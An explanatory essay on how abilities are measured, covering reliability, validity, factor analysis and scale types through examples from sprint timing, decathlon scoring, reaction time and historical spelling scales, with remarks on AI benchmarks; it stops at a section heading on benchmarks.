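# Measuring ability in people and in AI systems: running speed, spelling, chess, problem solving and general intelligence

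## What it takes to measure an ability

Ability testing means giving people a standard task and turning their performance into a number. Schools test spelling this way, athletics officials time runners, chess federations rate players, and psychologists estimate intelligence. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that studies the properties and meaning of these numbers. AI developers now test their systems similarly. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical settings fitted to large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers score these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

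Measuring an ability means using a test to show whether two people, or two AI models, differ in it and by how much. Suppose Anna spells 40 of 50 dictated words correctly and Ben spells 30. These scores show that Anna is the better speller, by ten words' worth of spelling ability, only if they meet three requirements. They have to be consistent, so that Anna would still come out ahead next week or with fifty other words. They have to reflect spelling rather than hearing or handwriting. And the ten-word gap between Anna and Ben has to represent the same difference in ability as the ten-word gap between Ben and a child who spells 20, which is doubtful if the list runs from easy words to hard ones. A test can do well on any of these requirements and badly on the others.

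### Consistency

Testers usually express consistency as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, each person is equally far above or below average on both sets, relative to the spread of scores in each. At 0, the two sets have no straight-line relationship. Below 0, high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. A correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the scores, so it stays the same if everybody gains five points the second time.

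Reliability is the correlation between two results that ought to agree. A tester can give the same test twice, some days or weeks apart (retest reliability), or give two versions with different questions built to the same plan (parallel forms). If people will take the test only once, the tester can split it, say into odd and even questions, and correlate the halves. Half a test is less reliable than the whole, so the tester then applies the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. If r is .60, the estimated reliability of the full test is .75.

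Split-half and retest reliability reflect different sources of error. A bad night's sleep lowers a person's scores on both halves of a test, so its effect shows up as error when the test is repeated on another day but not when the two halves are compared. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave 24 mental tests to 255 students in Texas and repeated them all two weeks later. Letter comparison, a test of mental speed, had a split-half reliability of .80 in the first sitting but a retest reliability of only .34. For Raven's matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, the two figures were .75 and .71. Judged by split-half reliability alone, letter comparison would have seemed the more dependable test. The average Raven score fell from 8.33 to 6.79 between sittings, although the students' ranking stayed fairly stable.

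Behind the coefficients is a simple model. A person's observed score is a true score plus a random error, where "true score" means only the average that the same person would get over endlessly many repeats. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the variance of the observed scores (the square of the standard deviation, or SD, which is the typical distance of a score from the average) is the true variance plus the error variance. Reliability is the true part as a share of the total. The remainder, 1 − reliability, is the error share, and a square root brings it back into points:

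standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

IQ scores are conventionally put on a scale with an SD of 15. On that scale, a reliability of .95 gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, and a reliability of .80 gives about 6.7. The standard error of the difference between two people's scores is √2 times as large, about 4.7 and 9.5 points, because both scores carry error. If two people have the same true score and errors follow a bell curve, their scores will differ by 10 points or more about 3.5% of the time on the more reliable test and about 29% of the time on the other. Robison and colleagues counted any reliability of .70 or higher as acceptable, so the less reliable test would meet their standard.

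A test's reliability depends on the group taking it. Among people of nearly equal ability, true scores vary less but the error stays the same, so the reliability coefficient is lower. Reliability also reflects only random error. The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint guide from the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies, distinguishes random fluctuations from systematic errors. A systematic error such as a wrong answer key shifts scores the same way every time, so it does not affect reliability.

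### What a score stands for

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after, such as spelling ability, anxiety or intelligence. That attribute is called the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Nobody can observe a construct directly, and no single external measure can settle whether a test measures it.

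Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing an interpretation of test scores as a scientist tests a theory. In their worked example, with invented figures, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The researcher then collects more data and finds that the scores correlate .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks unlikely and anxiety fairly safe. Cronbach and Meehl called the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network, and on their account a construct has only as much meaning as its network gives it. They also warned that high internal consistency may lower validity.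 Fifty near-copies of one question would correlate highly with each other but cover only a small part of the ability.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this reasoning to AI. If two mathematics benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which is convergent validity. The two should also agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a history quiz, which is discriminant validity. Otherwise, they may reflect only a general tendency to do well on benchmarks. Kearns also lists contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, among the things that distort scores. A model that has memorised the answers will score high every time it takes the test, so its score is reliable, but it is wrong to read that score as a measure of ability.

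Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. These two conditions replace the network of correlations as the basis for validity. A mercury thermometer meets them because heat makes mercury expand. Borsboom argues at length in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* that correlation is too weak a criterion, since almost everything correlates a little with almost everything else. Adults' weight correlates with their height, yet nobody calls a bathroom scale a measure of height. And if intelligence does not exist, no pattern of correlations can make a test a valid measure of it. On this account a test is either valid or not, whereas Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state the degree of validity as exactly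 as they could.

The causal account states more clearly what a test user would like to know. It is also much harder to satisfy, because it requires researchers to explain how an ability produces answers, and for most mental abilities nobody can describe that process in any detail. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because whether a test measures spelling may be a yes-or-no fact even though the evidence for it comes in degrees. Anyone choosing a test has to rely on that evidence.

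Part of the disagreement is about what "measure" means. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh worked out what would make the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" true under three theories of measurement.

- If measuring means mapping observed relations between people faithfully into numbers, the sentence is false, because two people with different patterns of right and wrong answers can get the same IQ.
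- If intelligence is simply the true score on the test, the sentence is true by definition, and so is its counterpart for every other test ever written.
- If intelligence is a latent trait, an unobserved quantity inferred from a pattern of answers, the sentence is true when expected scores rise with that trait and, among people equal on it, depend on nothing else.

The paper left the choice between these theories open. Borsboom dropped that conclusion in the dissertation and settled on the causal view.

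### Many tests at once

A single test gives little evidence about a broad ability, so psychologists often give many tests and study the correlations among them. In the Texas data, the pattern puzzles correlated .55 with a paper-folding test and .22 with letter comparison. Nearly all the correlations are positive once reaction times are reversed so that higher numbers mean better performance. Psychologists find the same result in one set of mental tests after another and call it the positive manifold.

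Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising such a table. It treats each test score as the person's position on a hidden dimension (a factor) multiplied by a weight (the test's loading), plus a remainder specific to that test. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate at .56. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table, and adds factors if one is not enough.

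Pooling tests in this way cancels some of the noise. In the study by Robison and colleagues, single tests had retest correlations between .34 and .80, while factor scores, each combining three tests, had retest correlations between .77 and .90. Reliable factors can still be hard to tell apart. At the first sitting, a factor built from newer tests of attention control correlated .90 with the factor for processing speed, and a model that merged the two fitted the results about as well as one that kept them separate. The merged model fitted slightly worse at the second sitting, so the data barely support giving the two factors different names.

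Principal component analysis looks similar to factor analysis but is simpler. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between people. The method has no separate term for error, and it always produces a first component. If ten tests all correlate .30 with each other, that component accounts for 37% of the total variation. If the ten tests are uncorrelated, it still accounts for 10%. Borsboom therefore objects to treating a large component as proof that general intelligence exists, because the procedure could not have shown that claim to be false. A factor model does test the claim, though only indirectly, if it could have failed to fit the data.

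An item response model goes down to the single question, or item. In its simplest form it needs one number for each person and one for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is the constant 2.718. When a person's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance is 73% for a person one unit above the question and 88% for a person two units above it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.718, whatever the question. Given the answers of many people to many questions, a statistician can estimate the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. The statistician can also place people who answered different sets of questions on one scale, if the sets overlap enough.

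The units are equal because the formula makes them equal. Moving from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as moving from 73% to 88% only on this curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same answers about as well and keep people in nearly the same order, but space them differently.

### Order and amount

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Order of finish in a race is an ordinal scale. It shows who beat whom but not by how much, so any relabelling that keeps the order loses nothing. Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are equal but its zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero. The same two temperatures are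 about 293 and 283 in kelvins, a difference of 3.5%.

Treating an ordinal scale as if it had equal steps can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two pupils in one class both score 4, and two in another score 1 and 6. The first class has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Squaring every score keeps all four pupils in the same order, but the averages become 16 and 18.5, which puts the second class ahead.

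Stevens placed intelligence tests among "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". The table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, adapted from his later work, lists raw test scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark. Some psychologists doubt that mental traits come in amounts at all. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme as a guide to which analyses people may run. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results. That dispute is about which statistics are permissible, and even if the statisticians are right, Anna's ten words would not thereby become equal to Ben's.

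Anyone who uses a test makes two inferences. The first is from the score to the ability tested, such as from 40 words out of 50 to the ability to spell. The second is from that ability to something people care about, such as from spelling to writing well, or from answering mathematics exam questions to being good at mathematics.

A score that is only loosely linked to what matters can still rank people by it, but less reliably. If a score correlates .7 with the thing tested, the thing tested correlates .6 with what matters, and the score has no other connection with what matters, then the score correlates .7 × .6 = .42 with what matters. If all three follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the higher scorer will also be better at what matters about 64% of the time. This modest edge grows with the gap between the two scores, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change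 it.

Conclusions about amounts are much easier to get wrong. Ten points mean the same amount everywhere on the scale only if the score has a straight-line relationship with the thing tested, with very little scatter, and the thing tested is related just as closely to what matters. A typing test meets the first condition almost perfectly, since words per minute have a true zero and equal units. Somebody who types 80 words a minute is twice as fast as somebody who types 40, but few employers would call the faster typist twice as good a secretary.

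The link between a measurement and what it measures can grow stronger over time, as happened with temperature. Cronbach and Meehl recount that people first judged temperature by touch, then found that a mercury column agreed roughly with touch and gave much more regular results, such as steady melting points. Kinetic theory eventually explained why the mercury moved, and people stopped using touch as the standard. Psychology has no such theory to fix the size of a unit of reasoning, only what Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork".

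AI research has no agreed unit of ability either, although claims about AI progress often depend on amounts. Saying that progress is accelerating means comparing one gap with another, which requires an interval scale, and saying that a model is "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale of questions answered, but a rise from 10% to 20% may reflect a small or a large advance in ability, depending on how the difficulties of the questions cluster. A model that already scores 100% can't show any further advance. On a chart of AI capability, the same series of models can therefore form a straight line on one measure and a steep upward curve on another.

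## Running speed: a test with a true zero

Of all the abilities people test, sprinting comes closest to meeting the three requirements of measurement. Seconds and metres are ratio scales, so a runner who covers 100 metres in 10 seconds has averaged twice the speed of one who takes 20. A timed 100-metre run also measures speed over that distance almost directly, whereas a spelling test samples a few dozen words and the tester has to infer how well the person spells the rest.

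Even with a true zero, the size of an improvement depends on whether we measure time or speed. Over 100 metres, a runner who improves from 12 seconds to 11 and one who improves from 11 to 10 each save one second, but the first runner's average speed rises by 0.76 metres per second and the second's by 0.91. Equal differences in time are therefore not equal differences in speed, although ratios carry over, since halving the time always doubles the speed.

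### Timing a sprint

Major athletics meetings use fully automatic timing. Loudspeakers behind the athletes give the start signal, sensors in the starting blocks detect false starts, and a photo-finish camera records thousands of frames a second at the line. Haugen and Buchheit's *Sprint running performance monitoring* reports that these systems resolve times to within 0.0005 seconds. The loudspeakers replaced the pistol at international championships in 1995. Sound takes about 0.003 seconds to travel a metre, so the runner in the inside lane used to hear the shot 0.02 to 0.03 seconds before the runner in the outside lane.

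An official 100-metre time also includes the runner's reaction to the starting signal, so it measures reaction speed to a small degree as well as running speed. Any reaction faster than 0.10 seconds counts as a false start under the rules, on the assumption that nobody can hear and respond that quickly.

Hand timing is much cruder. *Reliability and accuracy of handheld stopwatches compared with electronic timing* (2008) tested 26 newly trained timekeepers against an electronic system, using 248 split times from 18 runners over 200 metres. The two methods had a reliability coefficient of .988, and the stopwatch times were on average only about 0.04 seconds too fast. Yet the typical error, in either direction, was about 0.15 seconds. The stopwatches gave a faster time in 67% of splits and a slower one in 29%, so no fixed correction could turn hand times into electronic ones. The high coefficient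 shows that the errors were small compared with the differences among the 248 times, but not that they were small enough for judging one runner.

A faster sprint time can be a poorer performance if the runs were started and timed differently. Haugen and Buchheit give the example of a 40-metre sprint run in 4.4 seconds from a standing start, with the clock starting as the front foot leaves a floor sensor. This is a poorer performance than 5.0 seconds from starting blocks, timed from the gun, because the standing runner is already moving when the clock starts and loses no time reacting.

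Wind is the other large influence. A tailwind of 2.0 metres per second, the most the rules allow for a record, takes 0.10 to 0.14 seconds off a 100-metre time at sea level, and an equal headwind adds 0.12 to 0.17. A steady wind affects everyone in the same race, so the order of finish is still a fair guide to who is faster, but comparing times from different races is less reliable.

### How closely two runs agree

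Runners also vary from day to day. Holmberg, Olivier and Kelly (2025), in *The Reliability of 20 m Sprint Time Using a Novel Assessment Technique*, timed 30 highly trained male team-sport athletes over 20 metres on two days a week apart. The athletes had practised the procedure. They came at the same time on both days, avoided leg exercise for 72 hours beforehand and repeated their diet. Each ran twice on each day, and the faster time counted. A sensor started the clock when the back foot moved, so the times excluded reaction time.

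The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation. It works like an ordinary correlation, but the version they used also falls if the whole group speeds up or slows down between the two days.

| Part of the sprint | Average time | Standard deviation | Intraclass correlation | Standard error of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 3.09 s | 0.13 s | .95 | 0.029 s |
| 0–10 m | 1.82 s | 0.08 s | .93 | 0.022 s |
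| 10–20 m | 1.26 s | 0.05 s | .89 | 0.017 s |

A standard error of 0.029 seconds is about 1% of the time for 20 metres. The difference between an athlete's times on two days includes the error from both days, and about 95% of such differences should fall within 0.08 seconds either way. At the speed these athletes had reached, they covered more than half a metre in that time. Holmberg and colleagues set a lower threshold, 0.057 seconds, for calling a change real, but that figure allows for the error of only one of the two days. An improvement of 0.06 seconds after a month's training is therefore only weak evidence of progress.

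The last ten metres had the smallest error but the lowest reliability, because the athletes' times differed least over that stretch. The error there was 34% of the standard deviation, compared with 22% over the full 20 metres. Reliability would also be lower in a more uniform squad. If the athletes' true times had varied half as much, it would have been about .83 over 20 metres instead of .95.

Younger athletes are much less consistent. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of 10-Yard Sprint Reliability*, Wannouch, Leahey and colleagues (2024) tested 128 male and 70 female youth athletes on two days within a week. Ten yards is 9.14 metres, close to Holmberg's 10-metre split. The intraclass correlations were .80 for males and .76 for females, which look only moderately worse than Holmberg's .93, but the standard errors were 0.092 and 0.099 seconds, more than four times Holmberg's. The correlations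 were still fairly high because the young athletes differed so much from one another, with an implied standard deviation of about 0.2 seconds, against 0.08 in Holmberg's trained group. If Holmberg's athletes had had the same standard error as the boys, their reliability would have been only about .41. The studies used different starting equipment, which may explain part of the difference in error.

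Distance affects reliability too. A false trigger at a timing gate changes the recorded time by about the same fraction of a second in a short run as in a long one, while the differences between fast and slow runners grow with distance. Longer sprints therefore tend to separate runners better, but in *The effects of backward vs. forward running training*, young female handball players had reliabilities of .91 over 5 metres, .93 over 10 and .90 over 20.

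A tester can reduce random error by averaging several runs. The error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging four halves it. Haugen and Buchheit cite junior footballers who ran fifteen 20-metre sprints with a minute's rest between them and did not slow down, whereas runners may tire after three or four 40-metre sprints. Averaging runs from one afternoon does not correct for a bad day or for practice effects. Even the elite rugby players in *Reliability of Sprint Time and Force—Velocity Profiles During Sprint Acceleration* got faster from session to session.

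### Ten events and one total

Sprinting ability is narrow. Once the question widens to who is the better athlete, somebody has to decide how much a fast 100 metres is worth against a long javelin throw. The decathlon, a two-day contest of four runs, three jumps and three throws, does this by converting every result into points and adding them up. The IAAF (2001), the world athletics federation now called World Athletics, gives this formula for the men's 100 metres in its *Scoring Tables for Combined Events*, where T is the time in seconds:

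points = 25.4347 × (18 − T)^1.81

For a time of 11.0 seconds, 18 − 11 is 7, and 7 to the power 1.81 is about 33.9. Multiplying by 25.4347 and dropping the fraction gives 861 points. A time of 12.0 seconds earns 651 points and a time of 10.0 earns 1,096, so going from 12 seconds to 11 adds 210 points and going from 11 to 10 adds 235. The points scale no longer has a true zero, because somebody who runs 100 metres in 18 seconds is moving at 20 kilometres an hour but scores 0. The 10-second runner is 10% faster than the 11-second runner but scores 27% more. Officials add 0.24 seconds to hand-timed results before scoring them, so a hand-timed 10.4 earns 942 points and an automatically timed 10.40 earns 999.

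The numbers in the formula go back to March 1983, when five members of the federation's technical committee met in Prague with several statisticians and observers from three countries and agreed on nine principles for new tables. Under these principles, results of similar quality should earn similar points in every event, a specialist in one event should not be able to make up for poor results in the others, and the best athletes' totals should stay near the familiar 8,500. The committee could modify the old tables, use straight lines, or use curves that reward each further improvement slightly more. It chose the curves, partly because the existing tables for jumps and throws rewarded each further improvement less, which left top athletes little reason to try harder.

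The formulas came into use in 1985, and decathlons still used them in January 2026, according to Decathlon 2000's *Scoring tables for combined events* (2026). Earlier tables gave very different totals. C. K. Yang of Taiwan set a world record of 9,121 points in 1963, and World Athletics scores the same ten performances at 8,010 points on the current tables.

If one athlete beats another in all ten decathlon events, any sensible scoring table puts that athlete ahead, but when each is better at some events, the ranking depends on the weights. Roman Šebrle's 9,026 points in 2001 beat Tomáš Dvořák's 8,994 from 1999, although Dvořák had the better result in six of the ten events. The mathematician John Barrow's *Decathlon* reports a calculation by the sports scientist Wim Westera that set the scoring exponent to 2 in every event, because energy depends on the square of speed. Dvořák then leads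 by 9,468 to 9,318. The official exponents are about 1.8 or 1.9 for the runs, 1.4 for the jumps and 1.1 for the throws, so this change favours good throwers.

Geese (2004), in *Is a revision of the international scoring tables overdue?*, objected that the official tables undervalue some events. The ten best decathletes in history scored about 11% fewer points in the throws than in the sprints and jumps, and about 22% fewer in the 1,500 metres. Geese adjusted the exponents to bring the average score in each event closer to the average for the 100 metres, and concluded that Britain's Daley Thompson would drop from fourth to tenth on the all-time list. But the comparison gives Thompson's 400 metres of 46.97 seconds the points for 48.97, and the column of points is added up wrongly. With these errors and a smaller one in the discus corrected, Thompson comes fifth. The case for reweighting doesn't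 depend on Thompson's rank. One weakness is that the best decathletes may score less in the 1,500 metres because they train less for it, and they may train less for it because the tables reward other events more.

More timing or measuring could not settle who is right. Sebastian Coe, then the federation's president, conceded in the 2016 reprint that the tables "can never be a definitive measurement of the level of performance". Officials can still use the tables to rank decathletes by the same rule every time.

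### The search for a general motor ability

A decathlon total can be calculated whether or not the ten results share a common cause, but people who call someone a "natural athlete" imply that they do. Around 1930, researchers such as Brace and McCloy looked for a single motor ability that would predict both general athletic success and how easily people learn new movements. Evidence against such an ability soon appeared. *The General Motor Ability Hypothesis* (Hands, McIntyre and Parker, 2018) describes a 1930 study in which Seashore gave eight fine motor tasks to 50 adults and found an average correlation of only .25 between them. In 1961 Henry found almost no correlation between how quickly people react and how quickly they then move. He came to believe that motor abilities are specific to tasks, a view that prevailed and is known as the specificity hypothesis. On this view, even "coordination"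 and "agility" are not general qualities that a person carries from one sport to another.

Hands and colleagues want to revive the older idea of general motor ability in a modified form. They describe it as a capacity to learn, control and perform movements, which grows in childhood, peaks in adulthood and then declines. They think low correlations between tasks may reflect differences in practice, tasks that are too easy, or measurement error. They also point to newer analyses that find a general factor. In one, 1,619 ten-year-olds did ten motor tasks, and a single factor accounted for 45% of the variance. In another, with 330 adolescents and 13 tasks, a single factor accounted for 45.5% of the variance for boys and 59.5% for girls.

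Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a widely used children's test as fitting a model with one underlying ability, but its developers had dropped the tasks that did not fit. Both large factor studies found the general factor only at a second stage, by analysing the correlations among narrower factors.

Sigmundsson, Newell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Specificity of Motor Skills Hypothesis*, tested 80 children aged seven and eight on 12 tasks from two motor batteries and reached the opposite conclusion. No two tasks correlated above about .45. Placing bricks on a board and placing pegs in holes, which look like nearly the same skill, correlated .06. The first principal component captured 25% of the variance. It would have captured about 8% if the tasks were unrelated, so they had something in common, though not much. This evidence is also flawed, because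 almost every child got the best possible score on several tasks, and a task that hardly separates children can't correlate strongly with anything.

Seashore's average of .25 shows how both camps can find support in similar data. If all motor tasks correlated .25 with each other, a total over eight tasks would correlate about .73 with a total over eight different ones, so "general motor ability" would look like a fairly stable trait. But the same total would correlate only about .43 with any single new task. Of two people, the one with the higher total would do better at that task about 64% of the time. A physical education teacher could use such a score to find children with broad difficulties, but a coach choosing a sprinter should time the candidates with a stopwatch. Intelligence researchers have a similar argument about the general factor in mental tests, where the correlations are usually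 higher.

### Fast reactions and fast answers

Mental speed might seem to offer intelligence testing a measure like running time in athletics. In a simple reaction test, a person presses a key as soon as a light comes on. In a choice reaction test, there are several lights, each with its own key. Both tests measure time in thousandths of a second, with equal units and a true zero, and neither requires schooling or vocabulary.

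People with higher intelligence scores react faster on average, but the link is modest. In 2008, Sheppard and Vernon reviewed 172 studies with more than 53,000 participants and found an average correlation of about −.24 between intelligence scores and measures of mental speed, most of which were times. With a correlation of that size, if we picked two people at random and guessed that the faster one had the higher intelligence score, we would be right about 58% of the time.

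The figure depends on the task and on the people tested, as with sprinting. Many studies use students, who vary less in intelligence than the public does. Deary, Der and Ford (2001) studied 900 Scots in their mid-fifties, chosen to represent the general population. The participants' intelligence scores correlated −.31 with simple reaction time and −.49 with reaction time when there were four choices. Even the stronger correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation in intelligence scores unexplained by reaction time.

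Reaction time can be measured precisely, but it isn't an equally precise measure of intelligence, just as typing speed isn't a precise measure of skill at secretarial work. A person who reacts in 250 milliseconds takes half as long as one who needs 500, but it would be absurd to call the faster person twice as intelligent.

Response speed is the equivalent measure for AI. A language model, which is an AI system that works with text, writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers measure how long it takes to produce the first token and how many it produces per second after that. Both are physical quantities with a true zero. But the operator can often raise the speed by running the same model on faster chips or spreading the work over more of them. The model's numerical settings stay the same, and its answers do too, apart from small rounding effects. So a token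 rate depends on the hardware as well as the model, whereas a sprint time measures the runner. To compare two models' speeds fairly, a tester has to fix or report the hardware, much as athletics officials report the wind.

Extra computing power can also let a model work through a problem at greater length before it answers, which may well improve the answer but usually slows the response. A fast reply can therefore come from a weak model or from a strong one on expensive hardware, and a slow reply can be a sign of careful work. Speed still matters to the user, because a correct answer is no use after the deadline, and a quick model can check its work several times while a slow one is still writing. Tokens per second don't measure how much speed matters, which depends on the job.

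## Spelling: testing a sample of words

No teacher has time to test every word that a pupil might need to write. Around 1913 the American educator W. Franklin Jones examined 75,000 compositions by 1,050 schoolchildren and found 4,532 different words, according to Wilson and Hoke's *How to Measure* (1920). In a spelling test, the teacher dictates a few dozen words and uses the share a pupil spells correctly to estimate the share of the whole list the pupil could spell.

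Suppose a pupil can spell 80% of a very long list and the teacher draws the test words from it at random. The typical error in the percentage correct is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of the list the pupil can spell and n is the number of words in the test. With 50 words the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a score within 11 points of the true 80%. With 500 words the margin shrinks to 3.5 points, and with 20 words it grows to more than 17.

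Anna spelled 40 words out of 50 correctly and Ben spelled 30, a difference of 20 percentage points. If each of them had a separate random set of words, the 95% margin of error for that difference is 17.5 points. Anna is therefore very probably the better speller, but the true gap could plausibly be anything from 2.5 to 37.5 points.

Longer tests also rank pupils more consistently. If the pupils in a class can spell 70% of the list on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each gets a separate random set of words, the reliability of their scores is about .71 with 20 words, .83 with 40 and .92 with 100. Wilson and Hoke told teachers to use at least 20 words when judging individual pupils, and said that 40 would be more reliable. In practice the whole class usually gets the same words. An unusually easy set then raises everyone's score, which inflates the estimate of how many words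 they can spell but mostly doesn't change their order.

### The first spelling scales

The sampling formula treats all words alike, but some are far harder than others. Ashbaugh (1922), in *The Iowa Spelling Scales*, traces attempts to deal with this back to Rice, who sent fifty words to school superintendents in 1895. Twenty of them returned the work of more than 16,000 children. The results varied enormously, and after two months of visiting schools Rice concluded that much of the variation came from how teachers had given the test, since careful pronunciation could give away the spelling of several words. He then tested another 13,000 children under his own direction, but still gave every word equal value. His words included "necessary" and "picture", which fifth-grade pupils (aged about ten) in Ashbaugh's later data misspelled 77% and 5% of the time, respectively.

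Buckingham built the first true spelling scale in 1913. He started with 5,000 words that appeared in at least two of five popular spelling books, and looked for words that third-graders would use in speech but many eighth-graders would still misspell. After testing 270 words and then 100, he settled on two lists of 25, with a measured difficulty for each word. The lists were so short that an ordinary class in the upper grades could soon learn every word.

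Leonard Ayres of the Russell Sage Foundation used a much larger sample for *A Measuring Scale for Ability in Spelling* (1915). He combined word counts from 368,000 words of literature, newspapers, business letters and family correspondence, and kept the 1,000 most common. Schools in 84 cities dictated these to 70,000 children, 20 words to each child, which gave him 1.4 million spellings. Ayres then sorted the words into 26 groups, from A (easiest) to Z (hardest). Second-graders spelled the words in group A, "me" and "do", correctly 99% of the time. Eighth-graders spelled the words in group Z, which included "judgment", "recommend" and "allege", correctly 50% of the time.

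With these figures, a teacher could compare a class with children across the country. Third-graders averaged 73% on group L and fourth-graders 88%, so a third-grade class that scored 80% was about halfway to the fourth-grade standard. Later testers also reported results this way. The *Spalding Spelling Scale*, which uses words from Ayres and Buckingham, has norms from 57,337 students and gives scores from grade 1.0 to the first year of college. Grade scores are easy to understand, but children's spelling may not improve by the same amount every year.

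To make the steps of his scale equal, Ayres assumed that spelling ability follows a bell curve within each grade. He cut the curve off at 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average and divided the base into 25 equal parts, as Ashbaugh later did. Each step is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation, which takes the share of pupils who can spell a word from 46% to 54% in the middle of the scale, but only from 98% to 98.8% near the top. The steps are equal only if the bell curve is right, and Ashbaugh's main argument for the curve was that its results agreed closely with known facts. He listed the lack of a zero point among his scale's limitations.

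A single difficulty number for each word works only if words keep roughly the same order of difficulty in every grade. Buckingham found that most did not. In his data, 62% of sixth-graders could spell "already" but only 44% of seventh-graders could, even though he had thrown out the most irregular words. Ayres's published percentages rise smoothly from grade to grade, and Ashbaugh suspected that Ayres had smoothed them, which would make the scale look more regular than children's spelling is. Ashbaugh therefore made a separate scale for each grade, without smoothing out the dips. He used 2,977 words from Iowans' letters and collected at least 200 spellings of each word in every grade.

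Words that about half of pupils spell correctly are the most useful for telling pupils apart. A word that everybody or nobody can spell doesn't separate them at all. Test makers can't reliably pick out the useful words by judgment alone. Ashbaugh asked a university class of school superintendents and teachers to predict whether fifth-graders would do well, moderately or badly on each of 100 words. Excluding borderline words, their predictions were right 48% of the time, compared with about 33% for blind guessing.

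### What the score depends on

English spelling is more regular than its reputation suggests. Moats (2021) cites a 1966 analysis which estimated that a writer could spell half of all English words correctly from their sounds alone and another 34% with a single error, and that only about 4% were truly irregular. Joshi, Treiman and colleagues (2008) point out in *How Words Cast Their Spell* that children misspell irregular words such as "sword" and "enough" more often than regular words of similar length and frequency. A list of words like "stamp" and "strike" mostly tests whether children know the usual links between sounds and letters. Including more words like "sword" would make the test depend more on memory for particular words, and could change the ranking of children who are better at one than the other.

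The choice of words also affects what a percentage score means. The New York Times reported in *Many Errors in Spelling* that Ayres's 1,000 words made up about 90% of ordinary writing, and that 50 words made up half of it. A child who could spell only those 1,000 words would know a small part of the English vocabulary, but would spell nine words in ten correctly in a typical letter. Few readers would call the child a good speller, though, because almost every sentence would contain a mistake.

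Wilson and Hoke reported that one survey found very little difference in scores between dictating single words and dictating whole sentences, while other studies found slightly lower scores with sentences. They told teachers to pronounce words clearly without sounding them out, and to explain words that sound like other words.

Some tests instead ask pupils to spot a misspelling or pick the right spelling out of several. Recognising a correct spelling is usually easier than producing it, and pupils can guess. Suppose a test offers four spellings of each word, and pupils guess blindly when they don't know the answer. Someone who knows 80% of the words will then score 85% on average, and someone who knows 60% will score 70%, so guessing shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 15. Multiple-choice benchmarks for AI models have the same problem. A model that picks answers at random will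 score 25% on average on questions with four options.

### When the list is public

By 1922 the publisher had distributed more than 85,000 copies of Ayres's scale, and many schools probably taught directly from it. Ayres had warned that if teachers used the lists for drill, the scale would become "untrustworthy as a measuring instrument". But he thought the scale would do the most good where children had learned all 1,000 words so well that it could no longer measure anything. These were the words people used most, so learning them was worth more than keeping the scale usable as a test. After such drill, though, a child's score would be only weak evidence of how well the child could spell other words.

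Spelling bees with a published study list have the same effect. Suppose a bee draws its words from a public list of 4,000. Maya could spell 60% of such words without studying, and she memorises a random three quarters of the list. Her expected score is

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90

Leo doesn't study, but he can already spell 80%. Maya wins 90% to 80%, although Leo would beat her 80% to 60% on unfamiliar words of similar difficulty. The bee has measured preparation as well as spelling, and Maya would probably win again if it were repeated with other words from the same list. This example exaggerates a little, because studying 3,000 words also teaches patterns and word roots that help with new ones. A judge could find out how much they help by adding words from outside the list.

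If Leo also memorises three quarters of the list, he scores 95%. The order is right again, but the gap is 5 points instead of 20, so the judges would need more than five times as many words to separate the two equally clearly. Preparation can therefore reverse a ranking when it is unequal, and it hides most of the difference even when it is equal.

### Benchmarks as samples of questions

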